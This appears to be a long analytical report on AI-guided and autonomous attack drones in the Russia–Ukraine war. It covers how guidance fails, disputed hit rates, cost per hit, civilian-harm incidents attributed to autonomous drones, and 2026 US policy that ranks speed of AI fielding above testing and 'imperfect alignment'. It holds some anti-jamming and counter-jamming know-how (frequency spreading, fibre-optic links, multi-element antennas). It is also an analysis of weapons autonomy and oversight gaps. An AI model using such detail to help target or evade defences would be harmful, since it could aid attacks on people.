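The Pentagon would count a drone that homes in on a target chosen by its pilot as only semi-autonomous, but that choice may be a minute old when the drone strikes. CSIS reports that software now recognises targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, which is a minute's flight at 60 km/h. If the target turns out to be an inflatable decoy, or a bus stops beside it, a pilot who has lost the link cannot call off the attack.

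### How the guidance fails

The software has to tell the target apart from its background. A Ukrainian National Guard commander who goes by "Michael" told Forbes that he had tested one system a couple of times with inconclusive results, because it could lock on only when the target stood out clearly. He said summer was especially difficult. Forbes also reported that the systems had trouble following soldiers in woodland.

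Cheap cameras make it harder to lock on to a target before the drone enters the jammed area. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture covers 2 km of ground from 1 km away, and a tank 7 metres long takes up about two pixels. The tank takes up about seven pixels from 300 metres and 22 from 100 metres. A pilot who locks on early gives the software very little to follow, but one who waits for a better view may already be inside the jammed area. Zoom and better cameras ease the problem but cost more.

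Fog, rain, snow and darkness also weaken the sensors, and smoke would hide a target as fog does. Both armies use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions as decoys. CSIS reports claims that AI can spot decoys people miss, but it also lists decoys among the main unsolved problems. If the pilot mistakes a decoy for a tank, a simple image tracker will follow the decoy.

Guidance software can make a more dangerous mistake by confusing similar objects. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters (*Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge*, 2025) that guidance had enabled a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said that his system had learned from images of cars and motorcycles, and that it would adjust to a car he marked from two or three kilometres away. This helps when the pilot's mark is slightly off, but software that can correct a mark towards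 the nearest car might also pick the wrong car if two are close together.

Even a successful lock is not very precise. According to CSIS, drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weakest part. It may disable the tank without destroying it, and units that count the two results differently will report different success rates.

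### Where the success rates come from

The most widely repeated hit rates come from Max Makarchuk, who led work on AI at Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence start-ups. In July 2024 he told Reuters that he estimated most FPV units hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. He predicted that AI-operated drones could reach about 80%.

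In November 2024 a Reuters article in The Christian Science Monitor repeated the figures and still called the 80% a prediction. By March 2025 developers were telling Forbes that their drones could achieve 80%. CSIS reported that guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have been repeating the same number and the companies were selling drones. None of these reports gives the number of flights behind its rates.

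Michael rejected the claim that guidance does better than people, saying that a skilled pilot with good, well-adjusted equipment could also hit the target 80% of the time. But front-line operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed only 10% to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically reach 30% to 50%.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each person counts. In an invented example, a unit launches 100 drones, jamming stops 50, 10 break down, and 32 of the remaining 40 hit their targets. The unit can truthfully report a success rate of 80% for drones that reached the target area or 32% for all drones launched. If jamming stops at least half of all FPV drones, the average success rate per launch cannot exceed 50%, so Michael was probably describing good conditions or leaving out the drones that never arrived.

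The same distinction affects the claims for guidance, which helps only after the pilot has found a target and locked on. Suppose the pilots of 30 of the 50 jammed drones had already locked on. With guidance, those 30 also get through, so 70 drones reach the target. If 80% of those hit, the unit gets 56 hits from 100 launches. That is much better than 32, but a smaller gain than CSIS reported.

A simple trial could settle much of this. If 16 of 20 guided drones hit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, which is enough to show that guidance beats a pilot who hits 30% of the time. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. A government bonus programme already produces data on which drones are most effective, which ranked the Vampire,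 a heavy bomber drone, first for 2025. If the programme also recorded which drones carried guidance and how strong the jamming was, Ukraine could have a good answer within weeks, and it may already have one that it keeps secret.

Later evidence falls short of the forecast. In November 2025, people in the industry told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters that the software often still needed improvement and that its performance depended on battlefield conditions.

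### What each hit costs

A commander can still make a sensible choice without knowing the true rate. If a drone hits with probability p, he needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. The table assumes a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $150, which was Makarchuk's 2024 estimate for a simple system. The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100.

| Type of drone and hit rate per launch | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
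|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, 10% (Makarchuk's low figure for new pilots) | 10 | $5,000 | 22 |
| Piloted, 30% (the low end for most units) | 3.3 | $1,667 | 7 |
| Piloted, 50% (the high end) | 2 | $1,000 | 4 |
| Guided, 20% (assumed) | 5 | $3,250 | 11 |
| Guided, 40% (assumed) | 2.5 | $1,625 | 5 |
| Guided, 80% (Makarchuk's forecast) | 1.25 | $813 | 2 |

At these prices, a guided drone costs 1.3 times as much as an ordinary one, so it saves money if it hits more than 1.3 times as often. To save money, guidance must work more than 13% of the time for a new pilot who hits 10% of the time, and more than 65% of the time for a unit that already hits half the time. For a pilot as good as Michael describes, even perfect guidance would not quite pay for itself.

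The last column assumes that misses are independent. But a single jammer protecting the target may defeat all 22 of the new pilot's drones, just as a hidden flaw shared by every warhead could make a whole salvo of missiles fail.

Jamming can also make a guided drone more reliable than a piloted one, even if the guidance often fails. Suppose a pilot hits 60% of the time with a clear link and never without one, while a guided drone hits 40% of the time with or without jamming. If jamming cuts the link on half the flights, the pilot's hit rate falls to 30%, and if it cuts the link on nine in ten, to 6%. The guided drone does better once jamming cuts the link on more than a third of flights, although it still misses 60% of the time.

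Commanders also have reason to care about the number of launches because each one can expose the crew. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that Russian units such as the Rubicon Centre deliberately hunt Ukrainian drone operators. Ten launches give those units more chances to find a crew than two do. Part of the danger from an unreliable drone therefore falls on the people who fly it, and if the reliability argument is right, soldiers in this situation will demand something better.

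None of the published success rates measures how often drones hit the wrong target. If 10% of piloted drones hit their targets, 100 hits require 1,000 drones, and 900 go astray. If 80% of guided drones do, 100 hits require 125 drones, and 25 go astray. Guidance would then reduce accidental harm unless a stray guided drone were more than 36 times as likely as a stray piloted one to hit someone it should not. If the rates are instead 30% and 40%, 233 piloted drones or 150 guided ones go astray for the same 100 hits, so guidance does more accidental harm if its strays are more than about 1.6 times as dangerous. They might well be, because a drone that has lost its signal often falls in a field, while one that has locked on to the wrong car will probably hit it.

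### Ways to beat jamming without autonomy

Fibre-optic drones gave armies a way to counter jamming without autonomy, and they became a major weapon on both sides. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on radio electronics, reported that Russian FPV drones were trailing a thin fibre-optic cable back to their pilots. The cable carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to Molloy, the Ukrainians copied the idea a week later.

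A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but that 500 m of cable then cost $1,000. Enough cable for a 20 km flight would have cost $40,000. The company later bought spools from China, as Russian makers did. By January 2026 both armies' drones typically flew 15 to 25 km on a cable, and there have since been reports of flights of 40 to 50 km.

The cable makes the drone heavier and less agile and leaves less room for explosives. It also catches on trees. Russian fibre-optic drones flying through thick vegetation in Russia's Kursk region had to slow down so much that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Around the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, where fibre covered the ground, it wrapped around the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped them.

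Despite these drawbacks, the drones were effective. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, counts them among the weapons Russia used to attack Ukrainian supply routes, and judges in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* that this campaign likely enabled Russian advances near Pokrovsk and later near Huliaipole. The cables also let pilots fly into basements and stairwells, where a radio link would fail. A person steers the drone the whole way and can turn it away at the last second, so the cable protects it against jamming without reducing human control.

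Pilots can also change frequencies. In 2023 most FPV drones used bands around 868 and 915 megahertz, and over the next two years they spread across a range from 300–400 megahertz up to about 1,200. A jammer covering that whole range can put only about a twentieth as much noise on any one channel as a jammer of the same power covering 868 to 915, because the range is nearly 20 times as wide. Molloy writes that jamming along the front still does not cover the whole range. Many drones have also moved to digital video that hops between frequencies.

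A new frequency gives an advantage only until the enemy finds it. When the Estonian company KrattWorks sent its first reconnaissance drones to Ukraine in mid-2022, its managers thought they might have about six months before having to redesign them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*.

The American company Skydio fared worse. Its X2 drone followed requirements the US military wrote in the early 2010s, when its enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan did little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies and struggled badly against Russian jammers in 2022, as Skydio's staff had warned. Skydio employees then visited Ukraine more than 30 times and helped develop a drone that resists jamming and can fly without satellite navigation. The X2 had been reliable in the conditions the Pentagon specified. No rival had rushed its designers, and the lack of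 an enemy who could jam it had helped hide the weakness.

Crews can also attack the jammers. One of Molloy's interviewees said his side often sends one drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the others follow.

Russia's glide bombs are ordinary bombs with wings and a satellite-navigation kit, which aircraft drop from a distance. By February 2025 Ukrainian jamming had sent so many of them off course that Russia had to use far more bombs for the same result, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Glide Bombs Are No Longer Precise*. Russia responded with multi-element antennas, which can reduce reception from the direction of a jammer while still receiving satellite signals. In theory, an antenna with n elements can block up to n − 1 jammers in different directions. Russian bombs went from four elements to eight by March 2024 and to 12 by April 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence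 says that Russia is now mass-producing an antenna with 16.

Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty compared craters in satellite pictures to see whether the bombs had become more accurate. Few targets lie in open fields, so accurate bombs should mostly land elsewhere. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside fields, 1.3 times the number expected from random bombing (about 218). On the Huliaipole front in May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5. The journalists attribute the improvement to the new antennas.

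The increase is probably real, but the ratios are hard to translate into accuracy. Near Selydove, about 31% of the land was outside fields. If some bombs hit targets on that land and the rest fell at random, a ratio of 1.3 means only about 14% were on target. If 20% of the Huliaipole area is outside fields, the same method gives 25% for a ratio of two and 63% for a ratio of 3.5. The 20% is an invented figure, and a different one would change the results. The journalists do not know where the Russians were aiming. They found that accuracy fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were adapting.

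Clément Molin, an independent analyst who mapped 40% to 50% of reported strikes each month, found that about half of the glide bombs landed in open terrain, according to IntelliNews' *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*. He also found that accuracy ranged from as low as 10% in some sectors to 80–90% in others. Local jamming could explain these differences, which would mean that the antennas only partly overcome jamming.

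A bomb with a better antenna can only fly to coordinates chosen before the drop. This works against a building or a trench but not against a truck that has driven away. Small drones mostly chase moving targets, so they need a live pilot or tracking software.

Jamming therefore created strong pressure for a remedy, but autonomy was not the only one. Fibre-optic drones show that an army can respond quickly to a rival's jamming and keep a person in control. Autonomy became attractive partly for reasons that have little to do with jamming. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and steering an FPV drone by hand takes long practice, even over a fibre-optic cable. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

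### How much Ukraine uses it, and how it approves it

Ukraine adopted terminal guidance more slowly than the enthusiasm about it suggests. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with some AI, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it contracted for that year. Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister, planned a significant increase. By November 2025 Ukraine had introduced dozens of guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones. Russia uses the technology too. Forbes reported that its Lancet, a larger and more expensive attack drone, locked on to its target by itself in about a third of attacks.

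Kryzhanivska (2026), in the weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that people still controlled the overwhelming majority of drone missions in August 2026. That majority may include missions on which the pilot picks the target and software flies the last few hundred metres, so it does not show how many drones carry terminal guidance. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the current stage as "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and terminal guidance. Drones that search for their own targets remain rare by comparison, and units have stopped using some autonomous products that did not work well enough.

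The slow start somewhat supports the reliability argument. Few armies have been under more pressure to field anything that might help, yet Ukraine put AI in only a tiny share of its drones in 2024. Oleksii Babenko, head of the drone maker Vyriy Drone, told Forbes that machine vision was not developing as fast as his industry had expected. Limited money and production capacity may also have slowed adoption.

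Ukraine approves guidance modules separately from the drones that carry them. The authorities codify a module by entering it in a catalogue that follows NATO standards, then accept it into service, so the military can buy it in large numbers for many types of drone. This is faster than approving every combination of module and drone, but codification alone does not establish how often a module hits its target, which also depends on the drone. The Ukrainian company ZIR System needs several weeks to a month to fit its module to a new drone because each model requires manual adjustments.

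Much of the testing happens at the front. The American company Shield AI brought its V-BAT reconnaissance drone to Ukraine in 2024 and first flew it on a range where seven powerful jammers were operating at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 km behind the front and flew it a further 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence missile battery and passed on the coordinates for a rocket strike. Ukraine later ordered more than 200 Shield AI drones. The range test included the jamming that American requirements for the X2 had omitted, but one successful mission doesn't show how often the drone would succeed.

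Makers also keep changing the software after approval. They train small models on small sets of images and retrain them often as Russian camouflage and decoys change. Each update may fix a problem soldiers reported, but it also makes the previous version's results a less certain guide to how the new one will perform. Ukrainian units accept this because a module that worked well in spring may lose its targets in summer. They will quickly notice if an update makes the drones miss more often, but they may not notice if it makes them strike the wrong vehicle.

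An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thought that operators would remain necessary at least in the medium term, partly because a drone flying 200 km on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. He preferred that the operator first bring the drone to the target area, so that the software would have only a small area to search if contact then failed.

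## Drones that choose their own targets, and drones that units rejected, 2023 to 2026

Terminal guidance only finishes an attack that a person began. A drone that selects its own target is given an area and a description, such as military trucks on a certain road, and attacks something that matches. The Pentagon would class such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

Wreckage often cannot show which kind of drone it came from, because both need a camera and a small computer. A drone may also carry them only to navigate when satellite signals are jammed, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Tomahawk missiles navigated this way in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons to which the news site AIN contributed.

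Reports of such weapons have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. Early in the war, *Wired* wrote about Russia's use of the KUB-BLA, a small attack drone whose maker said it could identify targets with AI. *Wired* noted that it was unclear whether the drone had done so in Ukraine, but other outlets omitted that caveat, according to CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. In March 2026, wreckage resembling a Russian Lancet was found in central Kyiv, with coloured circles like those on another drone, the V2U. Some experts suspected an AI swarm. Radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov replied that a Lancet could not fly that far and that Russia had probably dropped the pieces from a larger drone to mislead people (Geekweek's *Roje AI czy dezinformacja?*).

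### The V2U

The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a range of up to 80 km. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described its key feature as "its ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Beskrestnov had already counted 30 to 50 V2U sorties a day in three areas of the front that May, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

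The captured drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer for AI made by the American company Nvidia, and a drive holding more than 100 gigabytes of images. Despite its title, UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* described the computer and images only as "potentially" enabling the drone to select targets. The images could also have been for navigation. The early V2Us had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot could steer them over the mobile network.

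According to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), Beskrestnov reported in September 2025 that he had examined a third V2U with no modem. Nobody could have steered these drones or approved their attacks in flight. The missing modems are better evidence of autonomy than the computer, though a drone without a radio could still fly to a fixed point that a person chose before launch. Beskrestnov also said that drones of this kind had attacked crowds at a market, but Telegraf gives no place, date or number of victims.

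### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is stronger for a Russian attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. *The New York Times* interviewed Ukrainian officials and investigators who had examined the wreckage, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their findings. The Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one transmitted no radio signals. They carried Jetson Orin computers.

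Investigators could also read the software, because the Russians had not encrypted it. They found pictures of terrain for navigation and, according to the Ukrainian experts, code showing what kinds of objects the drone would recognise and attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable. Such code is stronger evidence of target selection than a camera or a computer, because a drone that only navigates has no use for it. But the *Times* reporters photographed computers from two drones other than the one that killed the three people, and the description of the code comes from one side in the war.

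Ukrainian experts think that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. If so, a person chose the petrol station. The Pentagon might call the drone semi-autonomous, because its software did something close to picking the weak spot on a battle tank that a pilot had selected. The drone may also have worked as its makers intended. In that case the deaths resulted from a decision to attack a place where civilians were buying fuel, not from a mission failure or an unintended engagement.

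Other Russian drones may leave more to the software. Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, wrote that a Russian brigade was using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia. He thought some of Russia's AI drones were fully autonomous and others mixed remote and automatic control. He added that the recognition software often mistook other things for targets and that nobody should use it without a person involved (OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*).

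### The strike on Kyiv on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones, almost all at Kyiv, and 29 of them came within five hours. Ukraine's air force said most looked like the Geran-5, which can fly at 450 to 600 km/h and carries about 90 kg of explosive. They damaged the area around the National Opera and the German embassy, along with almost 40 residential buildings. The emergency service counted ten dead in the city and the mayor nine, according to Infokava's *Russian daytime jet-drone attack on Kyiv kills 10*.

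Kryzhanivska reported that the drones used an autonomous guidance system and linked the strike to the AIN and Molfar investigation. That investigation was published before the strike, so it cannot show what the drones did that day. It found a module called Susanin in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya. Susanin navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, using a computer about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized hobbyist board. Molfar says that similar hardware can hold a drone on a target that an operator has chosen, but that finding and classifying targets takes something more advanced, such as the Jetson Orin.

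Ukrainian intelligence published a parts list for the Geran-5 that includes satellite navigation, a Raspberry Pi-based computer and mobile-network modems, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. These parts are consistent with a drone that navigates optically or is steered by a person, but they do not rule out the drone choosing its own targets, since Russia may have changed the design.

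The claim that software chose the targets in Kyiv comes mainly from Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskiy. He said one set of Ukrainian jammers protected the capital against satellite-guided drones and another against radio-controlled ones, so Russia was hitting the city "at random" with autonomous guidance, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov*. He argued from the pattern of hits ("You can see this from today's events") and did not cite wreckage from that day. He also described two programmes for a drone affected by jamming, one that keeps searching for a target while the fuel lasts and another that strikes anywhere, as reported by Skuratov (2026) in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a summary of a *Financial Times* article.

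Poor navigation could produce a similar pattern. A drone that is one degree off course for its last 20 km arrives about 350 metres from its target. In September a Russian drone had hit the headquarters of Ukraine's security service, about 300 metres from the opera house. Nobody has shown that the headquarters was the target again on 2 December, but if it was, a small navigation error would be enough to explain the damage at the opera. Fakti.bg's *Нова руска технология поставя Украйна пред сериозно предизвикателство* notes that optical navigation also gets worse in bad weather and when the ground has changed since the stored pictures were taken.

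Russian officials say Ukrainian jamming pushes drones into civilian buildings, which Beskrestnov denies. Some of the damage came from drones that Ukraine had shot down. In one case, debris hit a nine-storey apartment block and injured seven people.

### Ukrainian drones on the supply roads

Ukraine has also relied more on software to choose targets, mostly along the roads that supply Russian forces in the south and in Crimea. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence-analysis company Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that developers trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Brown was describing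 what the drones can do, and reports of individual strikes seldom establish whether a person approved the target.

Ukrainians disagree about this too. One expert told UNN that AI was helping to select targets in practically every long-range drone strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units showed. Irina Terekh, head of the drone and missile maker Fire Point, told the same outlet that a person should make the final decision and that her company kept one involved. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukraine was testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. In June 2026 Beskrestnov still described this technology as in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*.

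The least certain Ukrainian claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, who said that around mid-2024 ten drones near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without human approval. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially denies fielding such weapons.

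This kind of software is better suited to supply roads than to cities, because a larger share of what the drone sees there is military. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. If half the trucks on a road are military, about 95% of the trucks it picks out will be military. If only one truck in 20 is military, fewer than half of those it picks out will be.

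The enemy's response can make mistakes more likely. Glavnoe.in.ua's *FT*, a summary of another *Financial Times* article, reports that Russian supply units have begun using smaller, less conspicuous trucks and taking worse country roads instead of the main R-280 highway. This hides them from Ukrainian drones, but it also puts trucks that look more like civilian vehicles on roads local people use.

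### Harm to civilians and friendly forces

Russia bombed civilian buildings long before it had these drones, so a drone that hits a school is not evidence of a software mistake. The World Health Organization has verified strikes on more than 3,000 Ukrainian healthcare facilities since 2022. In October 2026 Zelenskiy said Ukrainian intelligence had learned of an order from President Vladimir Putin to abandon earlier limits on air attacks. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that Russia does not strike schools or hospitals (The Irish Times, *Putin has told military leaders to abandon rules of war, Zelenskiy says*, 2026).

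In late September a jet drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* presents the strike as an example of the new generation of drones, but also quotes Colonel Yurii Cherevashchenko of the Ukrainian air force as saying it was difficult to judge how much AI Russia was using.

| Incident | Reported deaths | Evidence that software chose the target | What else could explain it |
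|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a market, by September 2025 | Not given | Beskrestnov's statement about drones without a data link | A fixed aim point chosen by a person |
| Petrol station, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | 3 | No antenna, and recognition code in the wreckage | An operator probably chose the petrol station |
| Locomotive, Odesa region, September 2026 | 2 | The drone's type, which can carry machine vision | A person may have steered it or marked the locomotive |
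| Kyiv, 2 December 2026 | 9 or 10 in the city | Beskrestnov's reading of where the drones hit | Navigation errors, debris or deliberate attacks on civilians |
| Shopping centre and apartment block, Kyiv, 3 December 2026 | At least 5 | The same general argument | The same explanations |

Of these incidents, investigators have reported physical evidence of target-recognition software only in Zaporizhzhia. Outsiders cannot attribute the deaths in any of them to a mistake by that software. The United Nations counted 372 civilians killed in government-held Ukraine in October 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, but this figure includes deaths from other weapons and does not count those from autonomous drones separately.

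None of these accounts describes an autonomous drone attacking its own side. Armies have little reason to publicise such accidents. The drones also fly mostly over enemy territory, where there are few friendly soldiers, so a clean record there is weak evidence of how the software would behave near the front line.

### What soldiers complained about

Ukrainian units have rejected some drones, including expensive Western ones. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that soldiers in Ukraine's security service had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril, in 2024. People familiar with the matter said the drones crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and were not signs of fundamental flaws.

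In early 2026, Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on buying more HX-2 drones from the German company Helsing. One of Helsing's selling points for the HX-2 is that its on-board AI helps it resist jamming, but Bloomberg described problems with launches and with jamming at the front. Helsing disputed the report. Both accounts rely largely on people or documents that readers cannot check, and neither gives a reliable success rate.

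More generally, developers and soldiers call the new AI weapons brittle and complain of short battery lives, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*.

These cases support Horowitz's argument that soldiers want weapons that work. Units gave up drones they could not rely on even though Ukraine was short of weapons. They had an alternative because Ukrainian factories were making cheap drones in large numbers, whereas American submarine crews in 1942 had to keep firing the unreliable Mark 14 torpedo. But the reported complaints were all about drones that crashed or missed, and none were about attacks on the wrong people.

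### Why one kind of failure gets fixed first

Soldiers notice a drone's misses much sooner than its hits on the wrong target, which are even harder to notice when the drone has no radio link to send back video. Small Wars Journal warns that such drones may leave no operator logs or recordings, so even a commander who wanted to review an attack might have little evidence.

Demand from the front can therefore make unintended engagements more common. In an invented example, 55 of every 100 drones hit a military vehicle, 40 hit nothing and five hit a civilian vehicle. A second drone films one attack in five, so the unit sees about eight misses and one hit on a civilian vehicle. It asks for fewer misses, and the programmers make the software less strict about what counts as a target. Now 70 drones hit a military vehicle, 20 hit nothing and ten hit a civilian vehicle. The unit sees about four misses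 and two hits on civilian vehicles. The failures it knows about have fallen from nine to six, although the number of civilian vehicles hit has doubled.

People who know about wrong hits may also have reason to keep quiet. Wood (2023) argues in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that punishing engineers for every fault makes teams show fewer errors without making the engineers better. He was defending open testing against public alarm about autonomous weapons, but the same reasoning applies to a unit that could face a war-crimes investigation if it reported a strike on a bus.

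Sending more drones can also hide the problem. Molfar remarks that even software with a 25% error rate could be good enough for an attacker, because there are so many drones. At that rate, sending two drones per target gives a 94% chance that at least one attacks the right thing. But an attacker who sends 200 drones at 100 targets should expect about 50 attacks on the wrong thing. The Air Force also made up for unreliable Atlas missiles by using more of them, but an Atlas that failed on its pad did not hit the wrong target.

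Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst quoted by Kryzhanivska, argues that Russia's daytime attacks on Kyiv are partly live tests, in which it uses residents' videos to see where its drones hit. If he is right, Russian engineers have another way to learn which drones struck the wrong building. Whether they correct these errors depends on whether their commanders regard hitting the wrong building as a failure.

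Rivalry helped push Russia towards this technology. Ukrainian jamming made satellite and radio guidance less useful, and Molfar adds that Russia lacks a satellite network like Starlink that would let people steer drones onto moving targets far behind the front. If Lee is right, Russia is also using software that often mistakes other things for targets, and civilians in Ukrainian cities bear the consequences. This fits the race argument better than any of the American cases after the Cold War. But competition may explain only Russia's haste. In the decision model, a military that ignores harm to third parties has less reason to wait for better software, whatever its rival does, and Russia was hitting Ukrainian hospitals before jamming gave it a reason to automate.

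Ukraine has more reason to care about mistaken strikes on the supply roads because many of the people driving there are its own citizens under occupation. Its commanders can still miss these mistakes, because the witnesses live under Russian control and Ukraine has good reason to distrust Russian reports of civilian deaths, even true ones.

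## Speed and reliability in United States policy, 2025 to 2026

Ukrainian and Russian developers can update a drone's software within weeks because they see every day how the last version performed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants American forces to adapt at a similar pace, and he cited Ukraine as his example in a speech in September 2026, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). By then he had spent most of the year telling the Pentagon to move faster. The race argument predicts such orders, but they are evidence that competition lowered reliability only if they changed what the Pentagon tested, waived or fielded.

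### The strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He ordered monthly reports on how fast the main projects were deploying AI and wanted troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

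Hegseth wrote that the United States must build on its lead, whereas in most versions of the race argument a military hurries because it fears that a rival is ahead or catching up. He named no rival in the public text and did not estimate any rival's progress, though a classified annex may do so. He attributed the pace of the race to American AI companies, whose products improve so quickly that a military can fall behind the market even while it keeps up with its enemies.

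Hegseth came close to adopting the race argument as policy when he wrote that moving too slowly is more dangerous for the Pentagon than "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its designers and users intend. If he meant that, he was telling the Pentagon to field AI that might not do what commanders want. Officials also use it for agreement between offices, in which case he was only telling staff not to wait for everyone to sign off. The second reading fits the surrounding passage, which is about learning speed and adoption rates. The first still seems slightly more likely, because people seldom describe a disagreement between offices as a risk to weigh against losing a race.

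If Hegseth meant the first, he applied the same ranking to very different systems. His strategy covers both a chatbot service for three million staff and AI agents that would help with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In the decision model, the more harm a failure does to third parties or the military's own forces, the harder it is to justify haste. A rule that speed always matters more could therefore be right for the chatbot but wrong for the targeting software.

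### Testing and the Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth also promised to eliminate "blockers", and his list includes "test and evaluation and certification". The grammar is ambiguous. He wrote of blockers *to* a series of things, including data sharing and hiring, which he plainly wanted more of, so he may have meant obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he counted testing among those policies. Either way, he told officials to weigh such risks "as if we were at war".

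To help enforce this instruction, he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Taken literally, that power covers Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and safety standards such as MIL-STD-882E, although the directive already let the deputy secretary waive its senior reviews in urgent cases. The board cannot waive the operational tests that federal law requires before the largest weapons programmes go into full production, but many cheap drones belong to programmes too small for that law to cover.

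The 30-day target puts a more definite limit on testing. Ruling out a mistake that happens more than once in 500 attempts takes about 1,500 trials without an error, which is 50 a day for a month, or 250 a day if testers repeat the trials in five different settings. This is easy with a model that answers written questions but much harder with software that suggests targets, because someone has to establish the right answer in every case, and simulated cases may differ from real ones, as the Navy's practice torpedoes differed from live ones. Hegseth ordered faster work on simulation, which may help.

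He also decided that future funding will depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it affects their missions. The word "reliability" does not appear in the public text. Usage partly reflects reliability, since soldiers tend to abandon tools that fail them, as Ukrainian units abandoned the Altius drone. But a program that occasionally recommends the wrong building can stay popular, because its users may never learn of the mistake.

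There is also a reliability argument for speed. The Skydio X2 struggled in Ukraine because it met outdated Pentagon requirements. Slow approval can leave a weapon certified for conditions that no longer exist. Hegseth's wish to update software faster than the enemy can adapt is a reasonable answer to that problem, but it does not explain why tests should be shorter.

### The dispute with Anthropic

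Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The requirement conflicted with the terms of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

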